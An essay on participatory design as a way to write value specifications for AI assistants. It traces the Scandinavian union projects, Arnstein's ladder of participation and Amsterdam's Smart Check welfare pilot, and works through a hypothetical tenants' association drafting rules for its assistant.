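# Participatory design as a source of value specifications for AI assistants

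## Participatory design, AI assistants and what counts as a usable specification

Participatory design is a way of developing technology in which the people who will use it or be affected by it share in the decisions about it. Scandinavian researchers and trade unions developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers were arriving in factories and newspaper offices, and designers have since used it in hospitals, schools and public agencies. An AI assistant is a deployed system, built on a language model, that answers or acts for people in conversation. A value specification sets out how an assistant should behave, in a form that developers can implement and others can check. The companies that build the models write most of these specifications themselves. Participatory design offers the people who use or are affected by an assistant a way to write one instead, provided that its methods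 produce rules a machine can follow.

### Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s and 1980s

In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union began its own research project, with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard, on the systems that managers used to plan and control production. Under the original, conventional plan, researchers would study a few systems, survey the union's goals and formulate its demands, while local unions at four workplaces acted as reference groups. Pelle Ehn, who later led the best-known of the Scandinavian projects, writes in *Scandinavian Design* that the union could not apply the findings to daily work. So local unions instead chose problems from their own shop floors, and researchers assisted them in groups that met for two or three hours at least twice a week. The most tangible result was a set of agreements with employers. A national agreement, signed in April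 1975, obliged managers to inform employees about new computer systems, in language that nonspecialists could understand, before putting decisions into effect. The name "participatory design" came later, as Stewart-Halevy notes in *News from Nowhere*.

DEMOS, a Swedish successor, worked with the local union at a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, where the state railway wanted to introduce a planning system called ISA-KLAR. Management set up project groups, each with at least one union representative, to interview repair workers about how they did their jobs. The groups broke the answers into small steps and added standard timings, so that the computer could issue instructions as detailed as "crawl into position" and "remove cotter pin". After two years, the union formed its own investigation group of 14 people, helped by DEMOS researchers, because its chances of influencing the system from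 inside management's groups had proved, in Ehn's words, "more or less illusory". The union demanded a halt until it had an agreement on design and use, and management accepted. New planning groups, half of them repair workers, proposed that everyone should learn the whole repair cycle and that teams should plan their own work.

ISA-KLAR was based on interviews with the people it was going to control, and union members sat on its committees. Recording how people say they work is therefore not enough to make a design participatory, and a specification that draws on participants' knowledge may still serve someone else's interests.

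The standard case is UTOPIA, which began in 1981 and dealt with page make-up and image processing at newspapers. Its founders had concluded from experience in the 1970s that a local union negotiating over a finished system can change little. They wrote in their research programme that existing technology left far fewer "degrees of freedom" than the unions' demands required (quoted in Lundin, *Designing Democracy*, 2011). The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers from Sweden and Denmark therefore set out to design the technology themselves. The unions behind the project represented some 120,000 printers, typographers and other skilled workers. Five union members took part in the daily work, according to *Co-operative Design* (Bødker, Ehn et al., 2000), a retrospective by project members.

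Ehn (1992) reports in *Setting the Stage for Design as Action* that the researchers started by drawing up system descriptions and requirement specifications from interviews, and that this went badly. The work went better once the typographers could act instead of describe. The group built mock-ups out of cardboard, paper and slides, including an empty box with "desktop laser printer" written on the top. In 1982 such printers existed only in research laboratories, but the box reminded the typographers of the proof machine they had used in the days of lead type, and they could work out what a new one might do for them. A typographer at a mocked-up workstation could explain that the screen should be big enough for a full spread, and could crop a picture to show what he meant by cropping.

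UTOPIA's results were mixed. In 1983 the project published lists of what workers should require of new technology, and unions used them in collective bargaining. The software was less successful, because the supplier ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing. Lundin cites an observer who found in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. Strong unions and favourable laws may account for much of the difference. But Göransdotter (2024) points out that tools for expert users also served to keep unskilled workers out of the trade. Journalists in the same newsrooms had their own interests, and Ehn thought that poor cooperation between the unions might frustrate the project more than employers or equipment vendors would.

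Two arguments supported the workers' claim to shape their tools. The democratic argument is that people should have a say in decisions that govern their lives, including at work. The argument from skill is that typographers know things about making up a page that no systems designer knows, so leaving them out produces bad tools. In UTOPIA the same people had both the stake and the skill, but sometimes different people have them. A tenant has a great deal at stake in the advice she gets about eviction but may know little housing law. The people who do know it are housing lawyers, who will not lose a home over the advice.

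The Scandinavian projects also had legal backing. A Swedish law that took effect in 1977 required employers to negotiate before major changes in production and gave unions access to documents, although the employer kept the final decision when talks failed. Users of a commercial assistant rarely have comparable legal rights.

Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Ehn concluded from the mock-ups that the most important rules of skilled work are part of the practice itself and resist formalisation. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write values down. People show that they know such a rule by carrying on correctly in a new case, but often cannot state it. Ehn calls this tacit knowledge, a term from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. He still thought a good description could serve as a reminder or a model case that helps people recall and discuss what they do, much as judges in the common law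 reason from earlier cases. The lists of 1983 could work in this way because the people who took them into negotiations already knew the trade. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about most trades but did not take part in the workshop, so a rule written for it has to be more explicit or come with examples.

### Neighbouring approaches

Bratteteig and Wagner (2014) treat participation as a share in decision-making. They describe design as creating choices, selecting among them, making them concrete and evaluating the result, and they ask which of these activities users take part in. This helps distinguish participatory design from several approaches that use similar vocabulary.

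In user-centred design, trained researchers observe or interview users, who perform set tasks or give opinions on other people's ideas. Sanders and Stappers (2008), in *Co-creation and the new landscapes of design*, call this "user as subject" and contrast it with the participatory "user as partner". They define co-creation as any creative act shared by two or more people, and co-design as designers and people not trained in design creating together throughout a design process. Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* that co-design is close to participatory design but usually lacks its political aim. They describe value-sensitive design as identifying the values of everyone a technology affects, including people who never use it, and building those values into the technology. Designers could do this and still make every decision themselves.

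A living lab is a standing arrangement for developing and testing a technology with its users in the places where they live or work. *Living Labs*, a page by the European Network of Living Labs (ENoLL), defines these labs as "user-centred, open innovation ecosystems based on a systematic user co-creation approach". The network expects citizens, public authorities, companies and universities to take part, but this arrangement does not specify who makes the decisions.

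In practice, people use these labels more loosely than the definitions suggest. Large American corporations adopted participatory design for office technology in the same decades, mainly to get better products at lower cost, and participants did not have to benefit (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, *Power to the People?*, 2022).

### How an assistant gets its behaviour

A hypothetical tenants' association wants to offer its members an assistant that answers questions about repairs, rent and eviction. It cannot afford to build a model, so it pays a large AI company for access to one. The association is therefore the deployer, the organisation that offers the assistant to users.

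The company began by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text, over an enormous body of writing. The result is a pretrained model. It has absorbed a good deal about housing law and about how people talk to each other, but it merely continues text and is not yet much use as an adviser. A further stage, post-training, turns it into something that answers questions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe three established methods for this stage:

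- Demonstrations: people write examples of good responses, and the model learns to imitate them.
- Ratings: people, usually paid labellers, compare pairs of responses. A second model learns to predict these preferences as a score, and the developer then trains the main model to produce responses that score highly. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- A constitution: the developer writes a fairly short list of principles, and a language model uses the list to compare responses itself. Those machine-made comparisons then steer the training.

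The alignment target is whatever the developer is trying to make the model match, such as a set of ratings or a list of principles.

The association, as the deployer, then writes standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation and which members normally do not see. It can attach sources, such as its own leaflets and the text of the housing act. When a member asks a question, software searches these sources and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The association can also add filters, which are separate programs that block or replace certain messages to or from the model. None of this retrains the model, and the association can change any of it in an afternoon.

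An outside group has no realistic influence over pretraining, which takes resources that few organisations have. It can influence post-training only if the developer invites it in, as happened when a company used public input to draft a constitution, or if the deployer runs an openly released model and has the money and staff to train it further. A workshop of tenants could, however, decide the instructions, sources and filters if the association agreed to be bound by the outcome. It could also write the questions the association uses to test the assistant before launch.

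This influence has limits. The model's earlier training affects how it interprets the association's instructions, and may override them where the two conflict. The company will also have rules that no customer can switch off, and it may replace the model with a newer one that responds differently to the same instructions.

The UTOPIA researchers would have recognised the position, since they started their project because other people's technology left too little freedom. Some of them later worked with a branch of the Danish labour inspectorate that relied on standard software, which could only be tailored. Bødker and colleagues concluded that the standard product had to be flexible, but that people at the workplace also needed structures through which they could promote their own interests. For the tenants, that might mean a standing right to revise the instructions after launch, when members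 have seen what the assistant does.

### Six requirements

How good does a written rule have to be before it governs an assistant? A value specification is usable if it meets six requirements.

1. Choice. A reader with two candidate responses in front of them can use it to pick one.
2. Conflict. Where values pull in different directions, it ranks them or gives a way of resolving the clash.
3. Extension. It gives guidance in cases that its writers did not foresee.
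4. Implementation. A developer or deployer can build it into an assistant with the means they actually have.
5. Checking. Someone other than its writers can establish whether the assistant's responses follow it.
6. Traceability. Anyone can follow it back to the people who set it and see what claim they had to do so.

These criteria are matters of degree, and they conflict with each other. For example, a rule narrow enough to check with a word search will hardly extend to new cases.

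Klingefjord and colleagues also list six criteria, theirs for alignment targets in general, and the two lists partly overlap. Three of their criteria concern steering the model (fine-grained, generalizable, scalable) and three concern politics (robust, legitimate, auditable).

| Requirement | Nearest criterion in Klingefjord and colleagues | Their wording |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Fine-grained | Values drawn from people should give "meaningful guidance for how the model should behave" |
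| Conflict | None of its own | They fault constitutions for offering no way to settle which principle has priority |
| Extension | Generalizable | "the elicited values should transfer well to previously unseen situations" |
| Implementation | Part of their definition of an alignment target | A data structure that developers can turn into an objective for training |
| Checking | Auditable, in part | "the alignment target should be explorable and interpretable by human beings" |
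| Traceability | Legitimate, and auditable in part | Affected people "should recognize and endorse the values used to align the model" |
| None | Robust | "it should be hard for a resourceful third party to influence the target" |
| None | Scalable | "wiser values are obtained the more participants are added to the elicitation process" |

Implementation is the broader notion here, because Klingefjord and colleagues have training in mind and the tenants' association will mostly use instructions. Auditability, for them, means that people can explore where the target came from and see which values bore on a particular response. Checking means comparing the assistant's responses with the rule, which is also necessary because an assistant might ignore a readable target.

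A rule can also be traceable or legitimate without being both. People may endorse a rule they didn't help make, and a properly constituted meeting may pass one that most users dislike. The case for participatory design rests on the stake and skill of particular people, so it requires a record of who they were.

Robustness and scalability have no counterpart among the six requirements because they describe the process that produces a target more than the resulting text. Robustness still matters, since a faction could pack a tenants' meeting. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that scalability matters because developers will not use a specification that needs mass participation to be accepted but gets worse as more people join. Their own proposal, the moral graph, records which values participants judge wiser in which situations.

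Their case against vague principles applies directly here. They list "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing" among the statements that one public exercise produced for a constitution. Neither helps anyone choose between two serious answers about rent arrears. Another item, "The AI should not give advice", is precise enough to separate responses, but it would rule out nearly everything the tenants' association wants.

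A good reply, which Klingefjord and colleagues consider, is that a capable model already knows roughly what people mean by "wise" or "appropriate", so a constitution could use the vague word and leave the detail to the model. They grant that this could work, but object that nobody would then know what the model's values were, or be able to make sure they were the best available rather than average or skewed by the training data. Models have improved greatly since 2024, and their answers under vague principles have probably improved too, which weakens the practical case for detail. But the two objections apply however capable the model is. They are especially serious for participatory design, because participants contribute only the word "respectful" if the model supplies its meaning.

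### The tenants' rule

Suppose the association holds a workshop and the members agree that the assistant should "be respectful". Some weeks later, a member writes to the assistant that there is mould in her children's bedroom and that the landlord has ignored three letters. She wants help writing a fourth to announce that she will stop paying rent. One candidate response drafts the letter, politely and well. The other first explains that in many places tenants who withhold rent can face eviction, then drafts the letter.

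Both responses are respectful. A reader who thinks respect means accepting an adult's decision will prefer the plain draft, while one who thinks it means being candid with her will prefer the warning. The principle therefore can't be used to choose between them or to resolve the underlying conflict between deference and candour. It applies to every conversation but doesn't settle any of them. Adding it to the standing instructions takes a minute, but the company has probably already trained the model to be courteous, so the line may change nothing. Two people checking transcripts for respect would agree about insults and little else. Tracing the principle back to a recorded unanimous vote doesn't help either. Klingefjord and colleagues ask whether everyone who supports such a statement has the same value in mind, and here the members clearly need not.

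Now suppose that the workshop goes on for another hour, over cases that members bring from their own lives, and ends with this:

> When a member asks for help with a step that could make them lose their home, state that risk in the first two sentences, then give the help they asked for. But if they have received court papers, draft nothing and give them the duty caseworker's number.

Under the rule, the response with the warning is better. The rule would also exclude a third response that warned her and then declined to write the letter. It resolves the conflict by requiring the assistant to be candid first and then still help. The member's safety overrides her wishes only when a court is involved. The phrase "a step that could cost them their home" covers rent strikes, but also changing the locks or subletting a room, even if nobody at the workshop mentioned either. It doesn't cover cases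 where the home at risk belongs to someone else, so if a member wants to report a neighbour for subletting, the response will depend on the company's training.

The rule now takes more work to implement. The main clause fits into the standing instructions, but the exception depends on a fact that the assistant may not have, so the association must also instruct it to ask about court papers and must keep the caseworker's number up to date in the sources. The association can now check the rule, for example by writing sixty test messages and having two members mark whether each response puts the risk in its first two sentences. The markers will seldom disagree about where the risk appears. They will disagree more often about which steps "could" lead to someone losing their home, and a short list of examples would reduce that disagreement. How often an assistant obeys such a rule has to be measured.

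The exception also has a flaw that illustrates Ehn's point about skill. Court papers about an unpaid parking fine would trigger it. A caseworker would never confuse those with a claim for possession of the flat, so she might not think to mention the difference when asked for a rule. Watching her handle a few awkward messages would probably reveal the distinction.

Traceability is the only requirement that redrafting cannot meet, because the text of a rule does not record where it came from. The association would have to keep a note with each rule of who proposed it, which cases they had in mind and who voted. If forty of the three thousand members came to the workshop, the note will show that too, and someone will ask what entitled the forty to set the rule for the rest, and why the caseworkers, who will answer the phone, had no vote.

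## Who takes part and how much they can decide

Forty members of the tenants' association wrote a rule for three thousand people. Before a workshop like theirs, someone has to decide whom to invite, which parts of the assistant are open to change, and what happens if the participants want something the organisers don't. Often the same few people make all these decisions before any participant arrives.

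### Recruitment

For *RelAItionship Building* (2025), Kim, Balloli and colleagues examined how 37 AI projects had found their participants, and interviewed five researchers about their own experience. Researchers or practitioners did most of the recruiting. They usually went through an organisation, such as a charity or an advocacy group, and mostly recruited people who would use the system or label its data. People who are affected by a system but don't use it are harder to reach and easier to leave out. For example, one team that built a tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients.

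All five interviewees relied heavily on personal networks. Approaching strangers can fail, and one researcher described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local nonprofits without starting a collaboration. Some groups also have reason to be wary of researchers, who work, as one interviewee put it, "in the wake of whatever the university that you work at has done" to the community. But the same interviewee said that staying with familiar contacts means "you're just talking to the same people with the same interests".

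The interviewers spoke to only five researchers, all of whom they already knew, and to no community groups, so the interviews are weak evidence for general claims. Many of the 37 projects reviewed left out details of how they had recruited participants. This is a problem for any value specification, because a rule from such a project cannot be traced to the people it came from.

The forty tenants were probably members who read the newsletter, had a free evening and felt comfortable in meetings. Birhane and colleagues observe that the people an invitation misses are typically the very worst off, who may have low literacy, no spare time or no connection to the right networks. In a tenants' association, they probably include the members closest to eviction. Online sessions and flexible hours help, and several of the 37 projects offered them.

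Some projects use stand-ins for participants. Delgado and colleagues found that one team had actors play patients while developing a health-counselling bot, and that an education project had teachers play children. One interviewee in industry consulted colleagues who shared a background with the intended users, but acknowledged that employees of a technology company might be "strange in different ways". Other teams train a model on participants' choices and use it to vote on their behalf. The tenants' caseworkers would be a good source on what members ask and where they go wrong, but a less reliable one on which warnings a frightened tenant would find patronising. The association should therefore record them as caseworkers and not count their views as the tenants' own.

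### Arnstein's ladder

The standard way to describe how much participants can decide comes from American urban policy. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a federal programme for run-down neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) called participation "a categorical term for citizen power" and ranked eight versions of it by how much power citizens have over the end product. The table applies these eight rungs to the tenants' assistant.

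| Rung | Arnstein's grouping | What it could look like for the tenants' assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Members run the assistant themselves and choose the supplier |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Members hold most seats on the committee that sets the rules |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | A rule takes effect only if the members' panel and the board both agree |
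| 5. Placation | Tokenism | A hand-picked panel drafts rules and the board decides which to adopt |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | The board surveys members about what they want |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | A leaflet explains the rules that the board has set |
| 2. Therapy | Non-participation | Members who complain about the assistant get a class on phrasing their questions |
| 1. Manipulation | Non-participation | An advisory committee exists so that its members' names can go on the launch leaflet |

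Arnstein defines tokenism as participation in which people can hear and be heard but "lack the power to insure that their views will be heeded". An arrangement can therefore be tokenistic even if the organisers listen. In an example from Denver, planners assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the education programme and agreed to set up credit institutions. The consultation worked well, but the residents could not have forced the planners to make this change.

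Consultation can also go wrong when everyone is sincere. Surveys had repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing what else was possible. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had been offered free health insurance. Members of the tenants' association could also be unaware of their options. Someone who has only seen chatbots that answer immediately may not think to ask for one that first checks whether she has received court papers.

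Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of a related problem, "participation-washing". Their examples include development agencies that manufacture consent in the communities where they work, and planners whose engagement procedures lend legitimacy to unjust plans. In each case an organisation gets credit for involving people while it keeps control. Unlike tokenism, which concerns how much power people have, participation-washing concerns what an organisation claims about that power. A board that surveys members and calls this a survey is on the fourth rung but has misled nobody. If it then advertises an assistant "designed by tenants", it is participation-washing.

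Sloane and colleagues also count much unrecognised work as participation. People who label images for low pay, or solve picture puzzles to prove that they are human, supply training data, often without having agreed to it. Assistants depend on similar work by raters, who compare responses in post-training. These raters influence a model's behaviour more than most workshops will, yet they have no say in what the model is for. Sloane and colleagues recommend asking such people for consent, letting them opt out and offering them compensation.

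### Four modes of participation

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder was a simplification. She wrote that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that a realistic ladder might have 150 rungs. Her ladder also has only one dimension, so it is a poor fit for an AI project where people may control one decision and have no influence on the next.

Delgado and colleagues ask four questions about a project: why participation is needed, what is open to participants' input, who is involved and what form participation takes. For each question, they place the project in one of four modes.

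- Consult: participants express preferences, for example by ranking options that experts have drawn up.
- Include: participants deliberate about options that others have defined.
- Collaborate: participants help create the options from which somebody then selects.
- Own: participants shape the process itself and decide the outcome.

The tenants' workshop was collaborative in form because the members wrote the rule. But if the board chose the topic and could discard the result, the workshop was only consultative in scope. Delgado and colleagues want project leads to state which decisions participants can make, though they do not hold that every project should aim for participant ownership.

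Participants do sometimes have ownership. Birhane and colleagues recount that in 2018, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days, enough to build a speech recogniser or a spell-checker. They then kept the recordings from companies that wanted them, and insisted that the Māori community itself should build any technology based on the data and be the main beneficiary. They had this power because they held data that companies needed and could not easily get elsewhere. The tenants have no such asset, so their influence will depend on what the association's board agrees to.

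### How much participants have decided in practice

Delgado and colleagues coded 80 research papers published up to 2023 to see how often projects reach each mode. All of the papers reported using participatory methods to design an AI system.

| What the projects did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Aimed to match stakeholders' preferences or values | 52 of 80 |
| Involved stakeholders in setting the system's scope and purpose | 8 of 80 |
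| Let them influence the model, for example its features or objective | 8 of 80 |
| Had project leads choose the participants | 74 of 80 |
| Elicited preferences or values, for example through interviews or role-play | 68 of 80 |
| Elicited them only once | 57 of those 68 |
| Involved community stakeholders throughout | 3 of 80 |
| Let stakeholders reject AI as a solution | 0 of 80 |

All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface. In most, the goal was a system that matched people's values, but researchers asked participants only once and interpreted the answers themselves. This means participants cannot correct a misreading or revise their answers after seeing what the system does. That is a serious limitation for a written rule, because flaws like the tenants' parking fine appear only when somebody tries the rule on a new case.

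The zero in the last row means that participants in these projects worked within an earlier decision to use AI. It does not measure how often people elsewhere persuade an organisation to drop the idea, because Delgado and colleagues searched for papers about designing AI systems, and a team whose participants had talked it out of using AI would probably not have written one.

Interviews with 12 researchers who wrote these papers suggest that few were content with this. They blamed deadlines, short grants and targets set by management. One described having to "fight more with management" for stakeholders' interests, and another was "a little jaded" about whether companies would change course because of what participants wanted.

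The more recent *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects expanded from an earlier review of 95, shows a very different pattern. It records every stage of development in which people participated, so one project can count several times. Participation is common in problem formulation (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57), less common in data collection (37), deployment (33) and design (24), and rare in model training (16) and model development (9).

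The two studies do not establish that people gained more say over time. In the 2023 study by Delgado and colleagues, a tenth of projects had involved people in setting a system's purpose, while in the 2026 atlas about two thirds involved them in formulating the problem. But the atlas includes only projects with a documented mechanism through which affected people or frontline workers can influence decisions. This rule excludes projects that merely tested a system on users, and would exclude many of the consultations in the earlier sample. The atlas also concentrates on public, civic and humanitarian work, while Delgado and colleagues drew on computing conferences, and the two studies use different categories. The atlas does not cover a later period either, since its projects started between 2006 and 2026.

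Mushkani's atlas is in effect a map of what organisations have documented, "not a census". Mushkani acknowledges that the searches ran mainly in English and German and favoured projects with a duty to disclose or staff to publicise them. Four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya) account for 71 of the 131 records, and 25 records have the lowest of three grades for evidence.

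Participation in building the model itself is nevertheless rare in both samples. This is more striking in the atlas, which selects for influence, although some participation may have gone undocumented. It matters less for the tenants than it might seem, because the instructions, sources and tests they can control belong to deployment, evaluation and governance.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Participants may object to a whole project, as they did in a well-documented case in Amsterdam. The city's Smart Check system gave each application for welfare benefits a risk score, so that staff would know which ones to investigate. Although Smart Check was not an assistant, the case is useful because a standing body that included people on benefits examined the plan and advised the city to stop.

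Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, reconstructs the Smart Check project from city records and interviews. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and wrongly suspect fewer of them. In the autumn of 2021 it presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 that included benefit recipients and advocates. The council was still opposed after two further meetings, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It considered the system disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

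In response to the advice, the city reduced the number of variables in the model and removed age, among others, because it could introduce bias. But it continued with the project. Tests in May 2022 showed that the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often than others, and the team adjusted the weights in the training data until the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. In the spring of 2023 the city began running the model on real applications, nearly 1,600 in all, alongside its caseworkers.

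Accounts of this pilot differ. According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers did, was no better at finding applications that deserved scrutiny, and was now biased against women and Dutch nationals. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Both accounts say the city could not rule out discrimination. In November 2023, twenty months after the council's advice, the responsible alderman stopped the project. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

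This is placation on Arnstein's ladder, because the council could advise but the city kept the right to decide whether there would be a model at all. The council's advice did improve the model, and Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a "crucial role" in development, which is fair with respect to the choice of variables. It is harder to credit the council with the decision to end the project. The alderman shared its concern about discrimination, but he ended the project only after a pilot that the council had opposed, and explained that he would have found enormous bias very difficult to justify. The council ceased to exist in 2024.

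Both the council and the city had a point, however. Stopping Smart Check meant returning to caseworkers, and when the city tested them for comparison, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said that the group had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in circumstances and the distrust that recipients faced. None of this was up for discussion, because the city had asked for views on an algorithm. In *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, Gautam (2024) argues that participatory designers should always explore alternatives without AI, partly to find out which needs call for it. In Amsterdam, that discussion would have been easiest in 2019,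 before the city had a model to defend.

The tenants' association could ask its members the same thing. Some may prefer a second caseworker on the phone to any AI assistant, even one with well-written rules.

### Reasons for letting participants decide

Listening to people is easier to defend than letting them decide, because the tenants' association could hear what its members know and then leave the rules to housing lawyers. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare democratic approaches, in which affected people determine what an AI system's rules should be, with epistocratic ones, in which experts do. How developers then build the rules in is a separate matter. They can use ratings or a constitution, and either could reflect the judgements of experts or of tenants, so a constitution is not democratic just because the public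 can read it.

One argument for the democratic approach is that it gives better results, since people know best what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum reply that its supporters still have to show that people would be better off than if experts decided, and to explain why voters sometimes seem to choose against their own interests. The Scandinavian projects support a narrower claim, that participants know things about their situation that experts miss. The council's comments on Smart Check's variables also fit this claim. Such knowledge is a reason to consult people properly, but it doesn't establish that they should make the final decision.

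A more ambitious version relies on the wisdom of crowds. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a vote between a right and a wrong option. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. With 41 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If each voter is more likely to be wrong, the chance that the majority is right instead falls toward zero as the group grows. With 41 voters who are each right 40% of the time, it is about 10%.

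A workshop does not fit these assumptions well. Its members talk to each other, and one vivid story about an eviction can sway everyone, so their judgements are not independent. Weaker versions of the theorem allow for some dependence, but as Steingrüber and Baum point out, experts could also vote and claim the same benefit. The theorem also presupposes that there is a right answer. Whether withholding rent can lead to eviction does have a right answer, which lawyers are better placed to give. But there may be no right answer to whether candour should come before deference, and people who favour democracy because moral questions are so uncertain can hardly assume that there is.

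The fairness argument for participation is that experts have their own biases, and that groups with a vote are unlikely to use it against themselves. This is plausible, but a vote protects only those who take part. The forty tenants' rule, for example, does not protect a neighbour whom a member reports for subletting. If recruitment misses the worst off, a participatory process may even make an unfair rule seem more legitimate than if an expert had written it.

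The legitimacy argument for participation depends least on results. Reasonable people disagree about values, and nobody can prove that one set of rules is correct, so some people must live under rules that others chose and that they disagree with. According to this argument, giving everyone affected a say can justify the rules politically even without such proof.

Steingrüber and Baum think this argument works best as an objection to coercion. In their example, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user because its rules forbid it. She is coerced if everyone has to shop through that assistant, but not if she can walk to a shop or use another one. The argument is therefore stronger when people cannot easily go elsewhere. Someone applying for welfare in Amsterdam could not choose a different city hall, so they had a strong claim to a say in Smart Check. A tenant who dislikes the association's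 assistant has a weaker claim, because she can open another chatbot on the same phone. Her claim would become much stronger if a landlord made one assistant the only way to report a repair.

This also gives supporters of expert rule a reply, since they can prevent coercion by ensuring that people can choose among several differently aligned assistants. They can also try to justify their rules with a method for deciding under moral uncertainty, such as weighting each moral theory and choosing the option that scores best overall. But democratic procedures such as voting and deliberation rest on values, including equality, that some of those affected may reject, and it isn't clear what justifies the procedures to them. People who disagree deeply may also find very little to agree on, as when the tenants settled on "be respectful".

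### Who is the public?

All these arguments are about "the people affected", and somebody has to decide who they are. For the tenants' assistant, they could be the forty, the three thousand members, tenants in the same buildings who never joined, the caseworkers, or the landlords who receive the letters. Each choice would probably produce a different rule about withholding rent. Amsterdam's Participation Council had 15 seats in a city with around 35,000 welfare recipients. The pilot's manager thought there was "too much emotion in that group" for it ever to approve. A critic of the council could add that nobody knows how the other recipients would have voted, but the elected city council was hardly better placed to speak for them, since its members learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

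Birhane and colleagues argue that participation organised by private bodies "cannot stand in for democratic politics". Citizens in a democracy have a right to hold decision-makers to account, whereas workshop participants are there at the convener's invitation. They think decisions on matters of major public concern belong with democratic institutions, above all where the state can use force.

Participatory design has usually had a narrower aim, seeking out people with a direct stake, often those with the least power, rather than a random sample of the population. This is defensible as long as the resulting rule applies only to the group those people come from. The forty can reasonably set rules for an assistant that serves their own association, if the association has given them the authority and other members can challenge the outcome, but they have no standing to decide how a company's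 model should treat tenants in general.

Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with participation, at least in some settings. They divide rule-writing into identifying the considerations that matter, weighing them and combining them into a verdict, and suggest that different people could handle different steps. For the rule on withheld rent, members could say what is at stake and decide how to weigh candour against deference. Lawyers could then add risks the members had overlooked and correct the clause about court papers. This division is sensible provided lawyers who reject a clause must give reasons and send it back to the members. If the lawyers can rewrite it alone, the members' role returns to the rung of placation.

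### Whether limited participation is better than none

Most organisations will not manage even this much. Several practitioners whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended the limited participation they could offer. One admitted, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," but argued that this was "better than nothing" and that getting 80% closer to a goal was still a win. The practitioner also pointed out that participants have their own lives and cannot come to the office to make every decision.

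Two hours with a caseworker could reveal that the rule on court papers also covers parking fines, and learning this would improve the assistant whatever the board's powers. But Delgado and colleagues object that some participation may be worse than none, because it can exploit participants, strengthen those who already dominate a group, or replace something more meaningful. For instance, if members later demand a vote on the assistant's rules, the board can point to the workshop and say that they have already been heard. Participants also give up their time. Arnstein quotes a woman in a heavily surveyed neighbourhood who complained that nothing ever came of the questions, while the interviewer earned three dollars an hour and "my washing doesn't get done that day".

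Practitioners are mainly concerned with the quality of the product and their critics with who holds power, so both can be right. A short session can improve the product without changing who holds power. It does harm chiefly when the organisers present it as more than it was, or use it to put off a real decision by the people affected. Organisers can avoid both on a small budget. An association that has money for only a two-hour session can still pay people for their time, and can state in the invitation which instructions participants may change and whether the board can overrule their decisions.

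## Drawing out values through diaries, workshops and examples

If the tenants' association spent a two-hour session asking members what values its assistant should have, they would probably say honesty, respect and accuracy. The company that built the model would have said much the same. Members have more specific views, but a general question seldom brings them to mind. In *Lived experience in dialogue* (Guan, Jadnanansing and colleagues, 2026), a young person said that the usual answer to a question about daily life was "kickboxing and school", although there was more to the day.

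Another drawback of asking members for rules is that their proposals can mix values with predictions. Someone who proposes that the assistant never discuss withholding rent may want fewer evictions and may expect silence on the subject to prevent them. That prediction could be wrong, even though she is entitled to want fewer evictions. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) calls this mixture "normative-empirical conflation" and proposes a way of consulting the public that avoids it.

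Designers try to get round both problems by giving people something definite to judge, use or make.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions to outputs | Actual responses from an assistant | Judgements about particular wording, with reasons | Subjects that the chosen responses don't touch |
| Diary | Some weeks of ordinary use | Real requests, the faulty responses and what the user did next | Faults the user didn't notice |
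| Role play | A situation and parts to play | The questions and tone that people use without planning them | The pressure of a real case |
| Imagined interfaces | Pictures, a blank screen, buttons and sliders | The kinds of control people want | Often, what the assistant should say |
| Deliberately wrong examples | Responses with a fault in them | The limits of what people will accept | What a good response would look like |

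Reasons matter for all of these methods. Ranking pre-written responses is quicker than discussing them, but a ranking doesn't record why people prefer a response. Two members could prefer the same letter to a landlord, one because it is polite and the other because it sets a deadline. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) therefore bases its principles for particular contexts on the reasons people give for their preferences.

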